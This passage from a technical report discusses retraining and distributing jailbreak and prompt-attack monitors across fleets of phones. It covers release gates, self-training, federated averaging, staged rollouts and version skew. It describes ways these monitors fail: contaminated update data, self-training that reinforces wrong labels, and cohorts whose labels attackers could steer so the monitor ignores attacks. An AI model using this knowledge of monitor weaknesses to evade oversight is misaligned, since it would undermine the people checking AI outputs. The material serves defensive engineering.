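Using a separate detector for each attack family avoids interference altogether but increases false positives. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of benign prompts can together flag up to 1%. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) says that giving each task new parameters is difficult under a strict limit on running time. Ten linear probes on the same activations need little computation, but ten text classifiers would probably be too slow on a phone.

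| Method | What a device needs to train this way | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored attacks and benign prompts | Puts a collection of working attacks on every device |
| Penalty | Two extra numbers per weight, or about 550 MB for 137 million weights at 16 bits | Protects old skills only approximately |
| Adapter | The frozen monitor and a small set of trainable weights | Can still change verdicts on old attacks |
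| Separate detectors | One detector per family, all run on every prompt | False flags add up, and a new attack may match none of them |

If the operator trains on a server instead, devices only have to download the retrained monitor, which is about 8 KB for a linear probe and 270 MB for a classifier with 137 million weights.

Some systems avoid changing weights at all. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) stores information about jailbreaks in three databases and updates those instead. Ming and colleagues object that such a system can store an attack only after encountering it and generalises poorly to variants.

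### Choosing the training examples

A fleet operator with private prompts may have very few examples of a new attack. Ming and colleagues start from about 30, which Sangfor's security team collects from customers, internal tests and public sources. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training items. Half are benign, including harmless requests in the same style or on the same topic as the attack, so that the guard doesn't learn to flag the style or topic itself. A full round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process.

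Ming and colleagues tested training only on the items that the current monitor gets wrong, using requests for help with gambling. They called an item hard if the monitor misjudged it at least once in eight attempts or had low average confidence.

| New items used for training | Number | Harmful items caught | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard items only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
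| Hard items, plus easy ones mainly from the label the guard handled worse | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |
| Hard items, plus easy ones mainly from the label it handled better | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |

The deployed guard missed most gambling requests, so most of the hard items were harmful. Training on them alone made the guard flag too much. Adding easy benign items corrected this and rehearsed what the guard already did well.

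Hard examples can damage other skills as well. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on harmless instructions. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time before training, 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, and 5.8% after training on examples with moderate ones. The damaging examples were often short-answer tasks that clashed with the model's usual style, so the result may not apply to a classifier that always answers "safe" or "unsafe".

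The training method matters too, at least for judges that write out their reasoning. In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues found that language models forgot more when they imitated fixed example answers than when they used reinforcement learning on their own current answers. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting during imitation, but the models then learned less of the new task. Ming and colleagues used reinforcement learning as a second stage in two rounds. In the role-play round, this stage raised the guard's score on every earlier threat, but it also replayed all the accumulated data, which could explain much of the gain.

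### Learning from the monitor's own labels

Piet and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter detector on one month of prompts that people had labelled. Each week after that, the detector labelled the new prompts itself, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same share as retraining with correct labels for every prompt. If all harmful prompts on the example fleet were jailbreaks of this kind, misses would fall from 840 a day to 60.

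Self-training, which trains the detector on its own labels, works when attacks change slowly. The detector still recognises most of this week's attacks, so most of its labels are right, and training on them prepares it for slightly different attacks next week.

Wrong labels can reinforce themselves if too many attacks change at once. When new attacks are so alike that the detector cannot learn to tell them apart, training with the usual loss moves its predicted probability for each one towards the share of the group labelled harmful. With a cutoff of 0.5, if the detector caught 70% of them, the probabilities all move towards 0.7 and it labels every attack correctly the following week. If it caught 30%, they move towards 0.3 and it labels every attack benign.

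Some of Piet and colleagues' other results show what happens with weaker labels. All of these detection rates are at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector and schedule | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model, one month of initial labels, weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Same model, one week of initial labels, weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
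| Same model, one week of initial labels, every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Model about a third the size, one month of initial labels, weekly | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Frozen 3-billion-parameter model with a trainable final layer, one month of initial labels, weekly | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In three of the five rows, self-training did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. Most of these results come from single runs, so one-point differences may be noise, but the gap between training on the detector's own labels and training on correct ones is consistent in the last four rows. Selecting data also hurt detection, which fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when the researchers retrained the full model on only the half of the data it was least sure about.

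A small monitor on a phone would label its own training data poorly and see too few attacks to learn from. A larger model on a server could label donated or synthetic prompts and train the small monitor on those labeled prompts.

Labels for new attack techniques need to come from outside the detector. Even after regular self-training, the detector missed most prompts from the two automated attacks mentioned earlier. If those prompts had arrived in its traffic, it would have added about nine in ten of them to the training set labeled as benign.

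Piet and colleagues also built a slower check that judges a suspected jailbreak by what it does:

1. It selects prompts that drew a harmful reply.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that text and sends each to a small language model.
4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

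This check caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had drawn a harmful reply in the two automated attacks, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. It needs the full prompt and many extra model calls, so it suits a server better than a phone.

### AdaptiveGuard and the missing test

AdaptiveGuard, the small guard from Yang and colleagues, retrains only when it meets something unfamiliar. It averages a prompt's activations in its second-to-last layer into a vector f(x), then measures the distance from that vector to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

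d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)].

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the training vectors vary. This formula, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where training prompts vary little. The guard selects a prompt if the smaller of its two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts. It then updates a LoRA adapter on the selected prompt.

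In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, this rule selected about 95% of the attacks, and about 97% of the prompts it selected were attacks, which implies it also selected roughly 3.5% of ordinary prompts. On the example fleet, the rule would select about 700,000 benign prompts a day and at most 20,000 harmful ones. Every update in the experiment used a known attack, but a live system that treated every unfamiliar prompt as an attack would train itself to flag new harmless uses.

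The rule can also miss new harms phrased in ordinary language. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, it never reacted to misinformation about territory or physical harm. Its final F1 on the territorial category was 18.8, compared with 99.1 for their own guard.

AdaptiveGuard adapted quickly to the attacks it did select. It learned from one prompt at a time, and Yang and colleagues measured detection on 50 other prompts of the same kind. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). Each update took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 GB of memory. After the updates, its median F1 on 954 prompts like its original training data was 85%.

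That F1 is less reassuring than it sounds, because 640 of the 954 prompts were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 80% if "unsafe" is the positive class. Full fine-tuning, which the researchers compared with LoRA, scored 80.0% and caught 100% of the new attacks. Because the updates contained no benign prompts, full fine-tuning may have taught the guard to flag nearly everything. LoRA's 85% suggests that the guard kept more of its ability to recognise safe prompts, but the false-positive rate would measure this directly.

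The main test could not show whether learning one attack erased another, because the guard restarted from the same checkpoint for each attack. In a further experiment, one guard learned all ten attacks in sequence. It caught between 86% and 100% of each when training stopped early, and 100% of each when it used all the examples. These scores came from testing the guard only on the attack it had just learned, which gives Rⱼ,ⱼ but not R_T,ⱼ. Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard retained what it had learned, but a guard that had forgotten the first nine attacks could have produced the same scores. Testing the final guard on all ten sets of 50 prompts, and on benign prompts, would show whether it had forgotten the earlier attacks.

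### Contaminated update data

A monitor that learns from what people send it gives outsiders some influence over its training. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that contaminated update data can cause both false alarms and missed attacks. Self-training is especially vulnerable to this because no person checks the labels.

Ming and colleagues deliberately keep one human step, in which someone from the security team confirms each new threat before the system generates training data for it. They say this makes the process hard to contaminate. A fleet operator can also record the source of every training item and limit how many may come from one device or account. If a batch later proves bad, the operator can remove it and retrain from the base model. Removing its effects is harder after a long series of small updates, because each later update started from weights that the batch may have changed.

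The test data need stricter protection than the training data. If live prompts can enter both sets, the same contamination can make the monitor worse and prevent the tests from detecting it.

### The release gate

A release gate is a set of tests that a retrained monitor must pass before any device receives it. Because retraining shifts the monitor's scores, the operator first uses the stored benign prompts to set a new threshold. The operator then runs the remaining tests at that threshold, using the same compressed file that devices will run.

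| Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Benign traffic, with dangerous-sounding prompts counted separately | False-positive rates on prompts not used to set the threshold stay within agreed limits |
| New attacks, including variants absent from training | Detection reaches the agreed level |
| Each old attack family | Detection stays within a few points of its best earlier result |
| Each harm category | Detection stays within a few points of its best earlier result |

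The monitor has to pass every test separately, since an average can hide a decline on one of them. If the monitor in the three-family example caught half the attacks inside code before it trained on them, the last round raised average detection from 0.77 to 0.86, even though role-play detection fell from 0.88 to 0.70. *DARWIN* (2026), which trains a guard against an attacker that keeps inventing jailbreaks, reports an average recall of 95.0% on nine benchmarks. That average doesn't show whether the guard got worse at detecting one family of attacks or started to flag more benign prompts.

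Sangfor's gate releases a guard if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its F1 on each earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points since the previous version. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. If it is between 90 and 95, the system runs the reinforcement-learning stage. After a second failure, people take over.

This gate has two weaknesses for a large fleet. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, a guard that catches every attack can wrongly flag 10.5% of benign items and still have an F1 of 95. Because the gate compares each version with the previous one, the score on a threat could also fall 4 points in each of five updates, or 20 in total, without failing the gate. Comparing with the best earlier result prevents this gradual decline.

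Small test sets make a gate unreliable. To be 95% confident that an updated monitor misses at most 5% of the attacks the old monitor caught in a given family, the operator needs to test it on at least 59 of those attacks, and it has to catch all of them. If it misses one, the operator needs at least 93 attacks in the test set.

Repeated attempts also weaken the gate. If a bad monitor has a 10% chance of passing by luck and the team submits ten bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The operator can limit the number of attempts and keep a second test set for the final candidate.

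### Formal bounds on updates

A release gate tests one monitor after training. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead calculate in advance how far the weights can move without breaking a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on old data. The result is usually a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If training moves a weight past a limit, the system resets it to that limit.

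Suppose a probe has weights (3, 1) and flags any input that scores at least 4. An old attack with activations (1, 2) scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If retraining can move each weight by up to ε, the attack's lowest possible score is 5 − 3ε, so the probe is certain to flag it as long as ε is at most 1/3. Suppose an update proposes the weights (2.2, 0.8), which would lower the score to 3.8 and cause the probe to miss the attack. Limiting each weight's change to 1/3 raises the first weight to 2.67 and leaves the second at 0.8. The score is then 4.27, so the probe still flags the attack.

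The method makes the box as large as possible while keeping worst-case accuracy on a sample of old data above the minimum. The guarantee then holds for any new data and any training method. Even contaminated data cannot push average accuracy on the old task below the minimum, though it could still create a weakness that the old data do not cover.

The guarantee assumes that the sample consists of independent draws from the same distribution as the old task. It also needs a margin for sampling error. For accuracy, the margin is

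√[ln(1/β)/(2N)],

where N is the sample size and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 items and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% requires a worst-case accuracy of 93.9% on the sample. The sample also has to be separate from the data used to choose the box. One average doesn't protect every harm category, so each needs its own requirement and its own sample. A new backbone voids a probe's guarantee, and compression can round a weight to a value outside its limits.

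The guarantee also does not ensure that the monitor will learn anything new. In one test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the next task was only 0.20 with an ordinary box, but it rose to 0.73 when the researchers used a few examples of that task to decide which weights needed room to change. An operator responding to a known attack has such examples.

In the most relevant test, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a single linear layer to detect hate speech from each of five models' text representations, calculated its box, and updated it on five other hate-speech datasets. The method guaranteed useful minimum accuracies on the original data, though results on the new data were sometimes slightly worse. The calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as networks get deeper, and the early layers may end up almost frozen.

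Linear probes therefore suit the method best. An operator who still has the old test data can test a probe retrained on a server, so the bound is more useful for training on phones, where nobody can test each result. The operator could calculate one box and send each phone two limits per weight, about 16 KB for a probe with 4,097 weights. Every phone could then train within the box, and an average of their weights would also stay inside it.

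## Synchronising monitors across the fleet

A retrained monitor protects a device only after the device installs it. In a fleet of a million phones, some will install it the same night and others a month later, and each will run it with whichever backbone it has by then. The operator has to decide where to train the monitor, what to send between the server and the phones, and how often.

### Three designs

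The simplest design is to train one monitor on a server and send it to every device. A second option is federated learning, in which each device trains its own copy on its own data and a server periodically merges the copies into one. A third is to give every device the same monitor but set the threshold separately for each device or cohort.

| Design | What devices send | What devices receive | Main weakness |
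|---|---|---|---|
| One central monitor | Score summaries and donated prompts | Monitor and threshold | One faulty file, or one attack that works, affects every device |
| Federated learning | Trained weights | Merged weights | Rare attacks count for little in the merge, and devices need labels |
| Shared monitor, local thresholds | Score summaries, or nothing | Monitor | Each device has few prompts, and its owner can influence the threshold |

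A fleet can combine central training with a separate model for each device. *EdgeSync* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with small models on edge devices that analyse video. The devices upload their most informative recent frames, a larger model labels them, and a central server retrains the models that most need it first. The server then sends back only the parameters that changed. Accuracy was about 3.4% higher than with existing methods. On a fleet of phones, though, the uploads would be users' prompts, which on-device monitoring is supposed to keep private.

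### Merging by averaging

Federated averaging, the standard way to merge, works in rounds:

1. The server sends the current weights to a group of devices.
2. Each device trains them further on its own data.
3. The devices send back their new weights, or just the changes.
4. The server averages the results and sends out the merged weights.

Hallak and Kem (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay*, write the average as

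θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ/n)θₖ,

where θₖ are the weights from device k, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total across devices.

If the monitor is a linear probe and the phones share a backbone, the merged probe's score for any prompt is the average of the separate probes' scores, weighted as in the merge. Suppose a new attack scores 5 and the threshold is 6. One phone trains on the attack, which raises its score for it to 9. If the server merges that phone's probe with those of 99 other phones that have the same amount of data and still score the attack at 5, the merged score is 5.04, and the monitor misses the attack. A quarter of the phones would need to score the attack at 9 for the merged score to reach 6.

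If 1,000 of the million devices have seen the attack and each merge uses 100 devices chosen at random, about 90% of merges will include none of the devices that have seen it. Some defences against malicious updates make this problem worse. For example, a server that takes the median of each weight instead of the mean ignores an update from a lone device.

Averaging is only part of the reason a rare attack counts for little. If each device takes one small training step, the weighted average is the same as one step on everyone's pooled data, so the attack would count for just as little on a server that trained on raw traffic. But an operator with examples on a server can give them more weight, as Sangfor does when it turns about 30 examples into 4,000 training items. In federated learning, the operator doesn't know which phones have seen the attack, so it doesn't know which updates to weight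 more heavily.

The merge also undoes useful local learning. The phone that had learned to catch the attack receives the merged weights, scores the attack at 5.04 and misses it again. A chemist's phone that had learned not to flag harmless chemistry questions would start flagging them again.

Getting labels is a bigger obstacle. *Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018), an early account of the technique in Google's phone keyboard, recommends it mainly for tasks where ordinary use supplies the labels. For example, when the keyboard suggests a search, the user either taps the suggestion or ignores it. A safety monitor gets no comparable signal when it misses a harmful prompt, and an attacker who could label prompts would label attacks as harmless.

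*Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) seems to be the only published test of a federated safety monitor. Three simulated devices with different shares of attacks trained a linear classifier on 407 labelled prompts over ten rounds of averaging. The merged classifier and a centrally trained one both classified all 102 test prompts correctly, so the test was too easy to show whether merging reduces accuracy. Only 51 of the test prompts were benign, and a perfect score on those is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 5.7%, or more than a million false flags a day on the example fleet. With only three devices, the test also could not show what happens when only one phone in a thousand has seen an attack.

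Sending weights instead of prompts gives less privacy than it seems to. When a linear classifier takes a training step on one prompt, its weights change by a multiple of that prompt's input vector. A single phone's update could therefore reveal a lot about the prompt to the server. Secure aggregation, described earlier for counts, would hide individual updates, but Jayathilaka left it for future work.

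No one seems to have published field measurements of a safety monitor, federated or otherwise, on a real fleet of users' devices. The experiments below mostly concern images, air quality and general language tasks.

### Thresholds set on devices

The operator can set one threshold per configuration, using results from many phones. Separate thresholds for each phone might suit different users better, but a phone that handles 20 prompts a day would need 250 days to collect the 5,000 benign prompts recommended earlier for a 1% target. Any attacks its owner sent would also contaminate the sample and raise the threshold.

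In an early example of estimating thresholds from many phones, Yang, Andrew and colleagues trained a small model for Google's keyboard to predict whether a user would tap a suggested search. The keyboard hid suggestions that scored below a threshold. While some phones trained the model, others tested it on their own data at several thresholds and reported how many suggestions each threshold would keep. Google then released the model and measured its effect in actual use.

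| | Estimate from phones | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions kept, middle threshold | 75.6% | 67.3% |
| Taps kept, middle threshold | 88.8% | 77.1% |
| Suggestions kept, strict threshold | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Taps kept, strict threshold | 40.5% | 32.4% |

Both thresholds hid more suggestions than estimated from the phones' data. At the middle threshold, the keyboard hid 32.7% of suggestions instead of the estimated 24.4%, about a third more. An error of the same relative size would raise a monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.3%.

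The likely cause was that the participating phones were not typical. They needed at least 2 GB of memory and had to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network, usually Wi-Fi. The server also closed a round once 80% of the selected phones had replied, which favoured phones with good connections. Most training happened at night in North America. The model did worse on the phones available during the North American day, which included older ones with weak batteries and many in India whose default language setting was American English. A monitor's operator who measures false positives on volunteers' phones would face the same bias, so the sample has to include old and badly connected phones.

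### Devices that drift at different times

A new hobby or a local news event may affect a few phones and leave the rest unchanged. Retraining the monitor on every phone each time wastes computation, but waiting until the fleet's average performance gets worse leaves the affected phones with a bad monitor. Han, Wu and Varghese (2026) studied this problem with image classifiers. Their system, DriftGuard, is unrelated to the toxicity classifier of the same name described earlier.

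The simulation had 20 devices and ran for 30 time steps. At each step, two or three devices started receiving a different style of image, such as sketches instead of photographs, either at once or gradually over up to four steps. The model has a shared part and a local part. The server groups devices with similar data and retrains a group's local part when that group's accuracy falls. It retrains the shared part, on all devices, only when the fleet's average accuracy falls.

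The table gives the results for one dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Cost is the total computation for retraining, in the paper's units.

| What the server retrains | Accuracy and cost, convolutional network | Accuracy and cost, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model on all devices, when average accuracy falls | 0.60, cost 0.54 | 0.59, cost 0.29 |
| Whole model, only on devices whose accuracy has fallen | 0.60, cost 0.48 | 0.57, cost 0.26 |
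| A separate model for each group | 0.60, cost 0.43 | 0.49, cost 0.40 |
| Shared part and group parts separately | 0.60, cost 0.16 | 0.59, cost 0.17 |

The combined design saved computation but did not improve accuracy. With the convolutional network, it needed one round of retraining on all devices, compared with 13 for the standard method. With the transformer, entirely separate models for each group did much worse, probably because the groups could no longer learn from each other.

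For a safety monitor, the equivalent would be a shared monitor with a small adjustable part for each cohort. A fall in accuracy would be harder to detect, because a monitor's operator usually has only score summaries, whereas the simulated devices had correct labels for their new images, so the server could measure accuracy. Grouping devices by their data would also be harder to do safely, because it could put people who send similar attacks in one group. If those people could influence the labels, they could train their group's part to ignore the attacks.

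Hallak and Kem gave each device its own drift threshold. They forecast temperature, fine-particle pollution and wind speed at 12 monitoring stations in Beijing, training on one year of data and then running for three. Station k raises an alarm when its forecast error exceeds

τₖ = mₖ + 1.4826 × MADₖ

in two successive forecasts. Here mₖ is the station's median error in the first year, and MADₖ is the median distance of its errors from that median. The constant makes the second term equal to one standard deviation if errors follow a normal distribution. A station with naturally erratic weather therefore gets a higher threshold.

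One alarm starts retraining at all 12 stations. Hallak and Kem include the unaffected stations so that a local change doesn't shift the shared model too far. Averaging limits how much one station can change this model, just as it makes a merged monitor slow to learn a rare attack.

Each station also replays old data as it trains. It keeps a fixed, representative tenth of its first-year data and a queue of the 300 latest samples. Four out of five replayed samples come from the fixed set. Each method's score is its error on new data plus any increase in its error on first-year data, so lower is better. Replaying from both sources averaged 0.156, compared with 0.176 for a single queue that gradually discards the old samples. Retraining without replay scored 0.189, slightly worse than never updating the model (0.188).

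The alarm rule would not work on a large fleet. With normally distributed errors, about 16% of forecasts exceed the threshold by chance. If successive errors are independent, a station exceeds it twice in a row about 2.5% of the time, so at least one of 12 stations is in alarm about a quarter of the time. Among a million phones, thousands would be in alarm at any moment, so the fleet would never stop retraining. Pooling evidence within cohorts avoids this.

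### Personal models on each device

Phones can also adapt the backbone itself to their owners. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three small models on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering science questions and solving arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 examples, and each model kept one LoRA adapter throughout, with no replay. The accuracies below are averages over all three tasks.

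| Model | Before training | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic | Backward transfer | KL divergence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.32 | −0.19 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.05 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.59 | +0.03 | 3.3 |

The same training left Qwen much better than it started and Gemma worse. Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic than they had been just before it. In a fleet with several backbones, personalisation that is safe for one may not be safe for another.

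The last column measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original's. For each prompt in a fixed reference set, the KL divergence is

Σ_y p_new(y) log[p_new(y)/p_old(y)],

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to y as the next token. A phone can calculate this without labels by running the stored prompts with its adapter on and then off, and it need only report the average. The number is a rough warning, though. Across 18 adapted models, a higher divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68), but when the tasks came in reverse order the correlation was only −0.29. An operator could use a high value as a reason to run further tests, or to switch the adapter off.

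None of these tasks involved safety, but a probe on such a backbone would need the frequent checks described earlier.

Training on a phone has been practical for years if the trainable part is small. *Continual Learning at the Edge* (Pellegrini, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2021) describes an Android app that learns new kinds of object from 20-second videos. The app stores 500 old examples as activations instead of images, using less than 2 MB. When it trained only the last layer, an update took 0.18 seconds after feature extraction, and final accuracy was 97.5% on old categories and 65.3% on new ones. Training the whole network took 500 seconds, and accuracy was 93.6% on old categories and 79.1% on new ones.

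Stored activations would also suit a monitor, because the phone would not have to hold the text of working attacks. But they would become useless whenever the backbone changed.

### Version skew

A phone that installs a new backbone but keeps its old probe and threshold runs an untested configuration. If 5% of the example fleet's phones do this and the update behaves like the worst Mistral one, those phones wrongly flag 15.12% of benign prompts, or about 151,000 a day. The other 95% produce 190,000 false flags a day, and the fleet's overall false-positive rate rises only to 1.7%.

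With three versions each of the backbone, monitor and threshold, phones could run 27 combinations. If the operator releases all three parts as one bundle, there are only three. A phone should download the whole bundle, check it, and then switch every part at once. A rollback also has to restore every part, because an old backbone with a new monitor is as untested as the reverse.

Keeping the old bundle for a rollback takes space, since two copies of a 7-billion-parameter backbone at 4 bits per weight need 7 GB. Probes are much smaller, so a phone can store an 8 KB probe and a threshold for every supported backbone and load the pair that matches the one installed. If no pair matches, the phone can use a text classifier instead.

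Many app developers don't control the backbone, because it comes with the operating system. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, developers who customise the iPhone's built-in language model must train a separate adapter for each toolkit version, because each version matches the model in a specific range of system releases. An adapter takes up about 160 MB, so Apple recommends keeping adapters on a server and letting each phone download the compatible one. A probe used as a monitor depends on the model version in the same way.

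The model can also change in a minor release. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* includes sample code with one prompt for the model in releases 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4. Apple advises developers to record the old model's output before the change and compare it with the new model's. Developers who keep prompts on a server can try a new one on a small group of users and roll it back if it causes problems. On Windows PCs, the built-in Phi Silica model updates automatically. But Microsoft's *KB5124880* covers only machines with Intel processors that already have the latest system update, so two PCs with the same app can have different models.

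The maker can also withdraw the feature that a monitor depends on. Apple confirmed, in a reply in Apple Developer Forums' *Adapter Training Toolkit*, that it no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. A developer who had built a safety monitor as an adapter would have to rebuild it for phones with the new system while maintaining the adapter for phones that had not updated.

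### Two updates that failed everywhere

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and the computers began to crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between the new rules and the program already on the computers. One rule checked a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its data and crashed the system.

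The mismatch had existed since February. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position and so never read it, and several updates had worked. The company's validation tool did not catch the error either, because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had checked the rules against a description of the installed software instead of running them in the software. An operator who tests a new threshold with scores from a server's copy of the backbone makes a similar mistake.

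CrowdStrike had also not released the rules in stages. It now starts with a trial release and moves to gradually larger groups of computers, collecting data between groups and rolling back the update if problems appear. Customers can now choose when and where such updates arrive. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure. Some computers had been stuck in a loop of restarts. A machine in that state may be unable to download a fix, so each device should keep a working version that it can restore by itself.

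An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, shows what version skew adds to such a failure. Cloudflare's network uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new file listing the model's input features, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

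The same file made machines with the newer traffic software return error pages, while machines with the older software kept working but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors. At first, good and bad files alternated because only part of the database had changed, and engineers suspected an attack. Traffic mostly recovered after three hours, when they sent out an earlier version of the file.

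Both failures came from small data files used to respond quickly to new threats. A monitor's threshold is also a small data file, so a change to it needs the same release stages as a new model. Cloudflare already released software gradually and now does the same with configuration files. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps the last good one, and if there is none, it lets traffic through. Keeping the last good file suits a safety monitor as long as that file still matches the backbone, but letting traffic through may not, because it leaves users with no monitor.

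### A staged release on the example fleet

Suppose the operator sends a new bundle to 1% of devices, then 10%, then all of them. The table shows what the operator can learn in a day at each stage. The last row is the standard deviation of the daily flag count, calculated as if flags were independent, so it understates the real variation.

| | 1% of devices | 10% of devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|---|
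| Prompts | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| False flags | 1,998 | 19,980 | 199,800 |
| True flags | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Extra flags if the false-positive rate doubles | 1,998 | 19,980 | 199,800 |
| Flags lost if detection halves | 70 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Typical chance variation in flags | 46 | 146 | 462 |

At the 1% stage, the operator expects about 89 flags an hour, give or take 9. If the false-positive rate doubles, the count rises to about 172, which is obvious within hours. The operator should compare updated phones with those that have not updated yet, over the same hours, so that the effect of a news event or the time of day is not mistaken for a fault.

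A halved detection rate is much harder to see. It cuts daily flags by 70, from about 2,140, and chance produces a drop that large about one day in 15. At the 10% stage, the loss of 700 flags a day stands out from the noise, but a fall in the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.965% would look the same, so the operator might even welcome the result as a slight reduction in false alarms.

The operator therefore needs to run the labelled test set before each stage. Later stages may include chips, compression formats and system versions that were missing from the first. By the formula given earlier for stored items, about 15 to 20 harmful prompts are enough to notice a fall in detection from 70% to 35%, while noticing a fall of 10 points takes at least 60 prompts in each harm category. The tests should run on the operator's own phones so that working attacks stay off users' devices.

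A random 1% also contains very few of the rarer phones. A phone model that makes up 0.1% of the fleet would have about ten devices in the first stage, which together would produce two false flags a day, so even a threefold increase could go unnoticed. The operator can include more of each rare configuration and extend the stage until each has produced enough prompts.

Each stage should also last at least a full day. If phones install updates only when charging and on Wi-Fi, those that update in the first few hours will be as atypical as the phones in Google's training rounds.

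### How often to synchronise

The age of protection is the time since the operator released the monitor version that a device is running. With weekly releases, a phone that is always online has a monitor between 0 and 7 days old, or 3.5 days on average. Suppose that at any moment 10% of phones are partway through a month offline, still running their model. On average they have been offline for 15 days, and their monitor was already 3.5 days old when they lost contact, so its average age is 18.5 days. The oldest is 37 days. The fleet's average is

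0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 18.5 = 5.0 days.

More frequent releases lower this figure but give faults more chances to reach the whole fleet. The last column is based on the assumption that one release in a thousand has a serious fault that every test misses.

| Releases | Average age, online phones | Average age, offline phones | Average age, whole fleet | Chance of a serious fault in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
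| Daily | 0.5 days | 15.5 days | 2.0 days | 31% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 18.5 days | 5.0 days | 5% |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 16.5 days | 1% |

Suppose a new attack makes up a tenth of the example fleet's harmful prompts, and the old monitor misses all of it while the new one catches 70%. Each day of delay across the fleet then lets through 1,400 prompts that the new monitor would have caught. Daily releases would reach online phones three days sooner on average than weekly ones and catch about 3,800 more harmful prompts per new attack. Hourly releases would add little, because offline phones keep the average age of the fleet's monitors at 1.5 days or more. Those phones need to update as soon as they reconnect.

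Releasing in stages adds further delay. A day at 1% of the fleet and another at 10% would lead to about 2,600 more missed prompts than an immediate release to everyone. But stages limit the effect of faults. One that doubles false positives and takes three hours to stop produces about 250 extra false flags at the 1% stage, compared with 25,000 across the whole fleet. A fault that crashes the phone would reach 10,000 people at the 1% stage instead of a million.

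A team can release often and still roll out each change in careful stages if the releases overlap. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of one service in a single week, each spreading in waves while others were under way. Its free customers receive each change first, and the most critical groups receive changes less often. In a fleet of monitors, however, overlapping releases mean that more versions run at once, so each cohort is smaller and takes longer to produce enough flags to judge.
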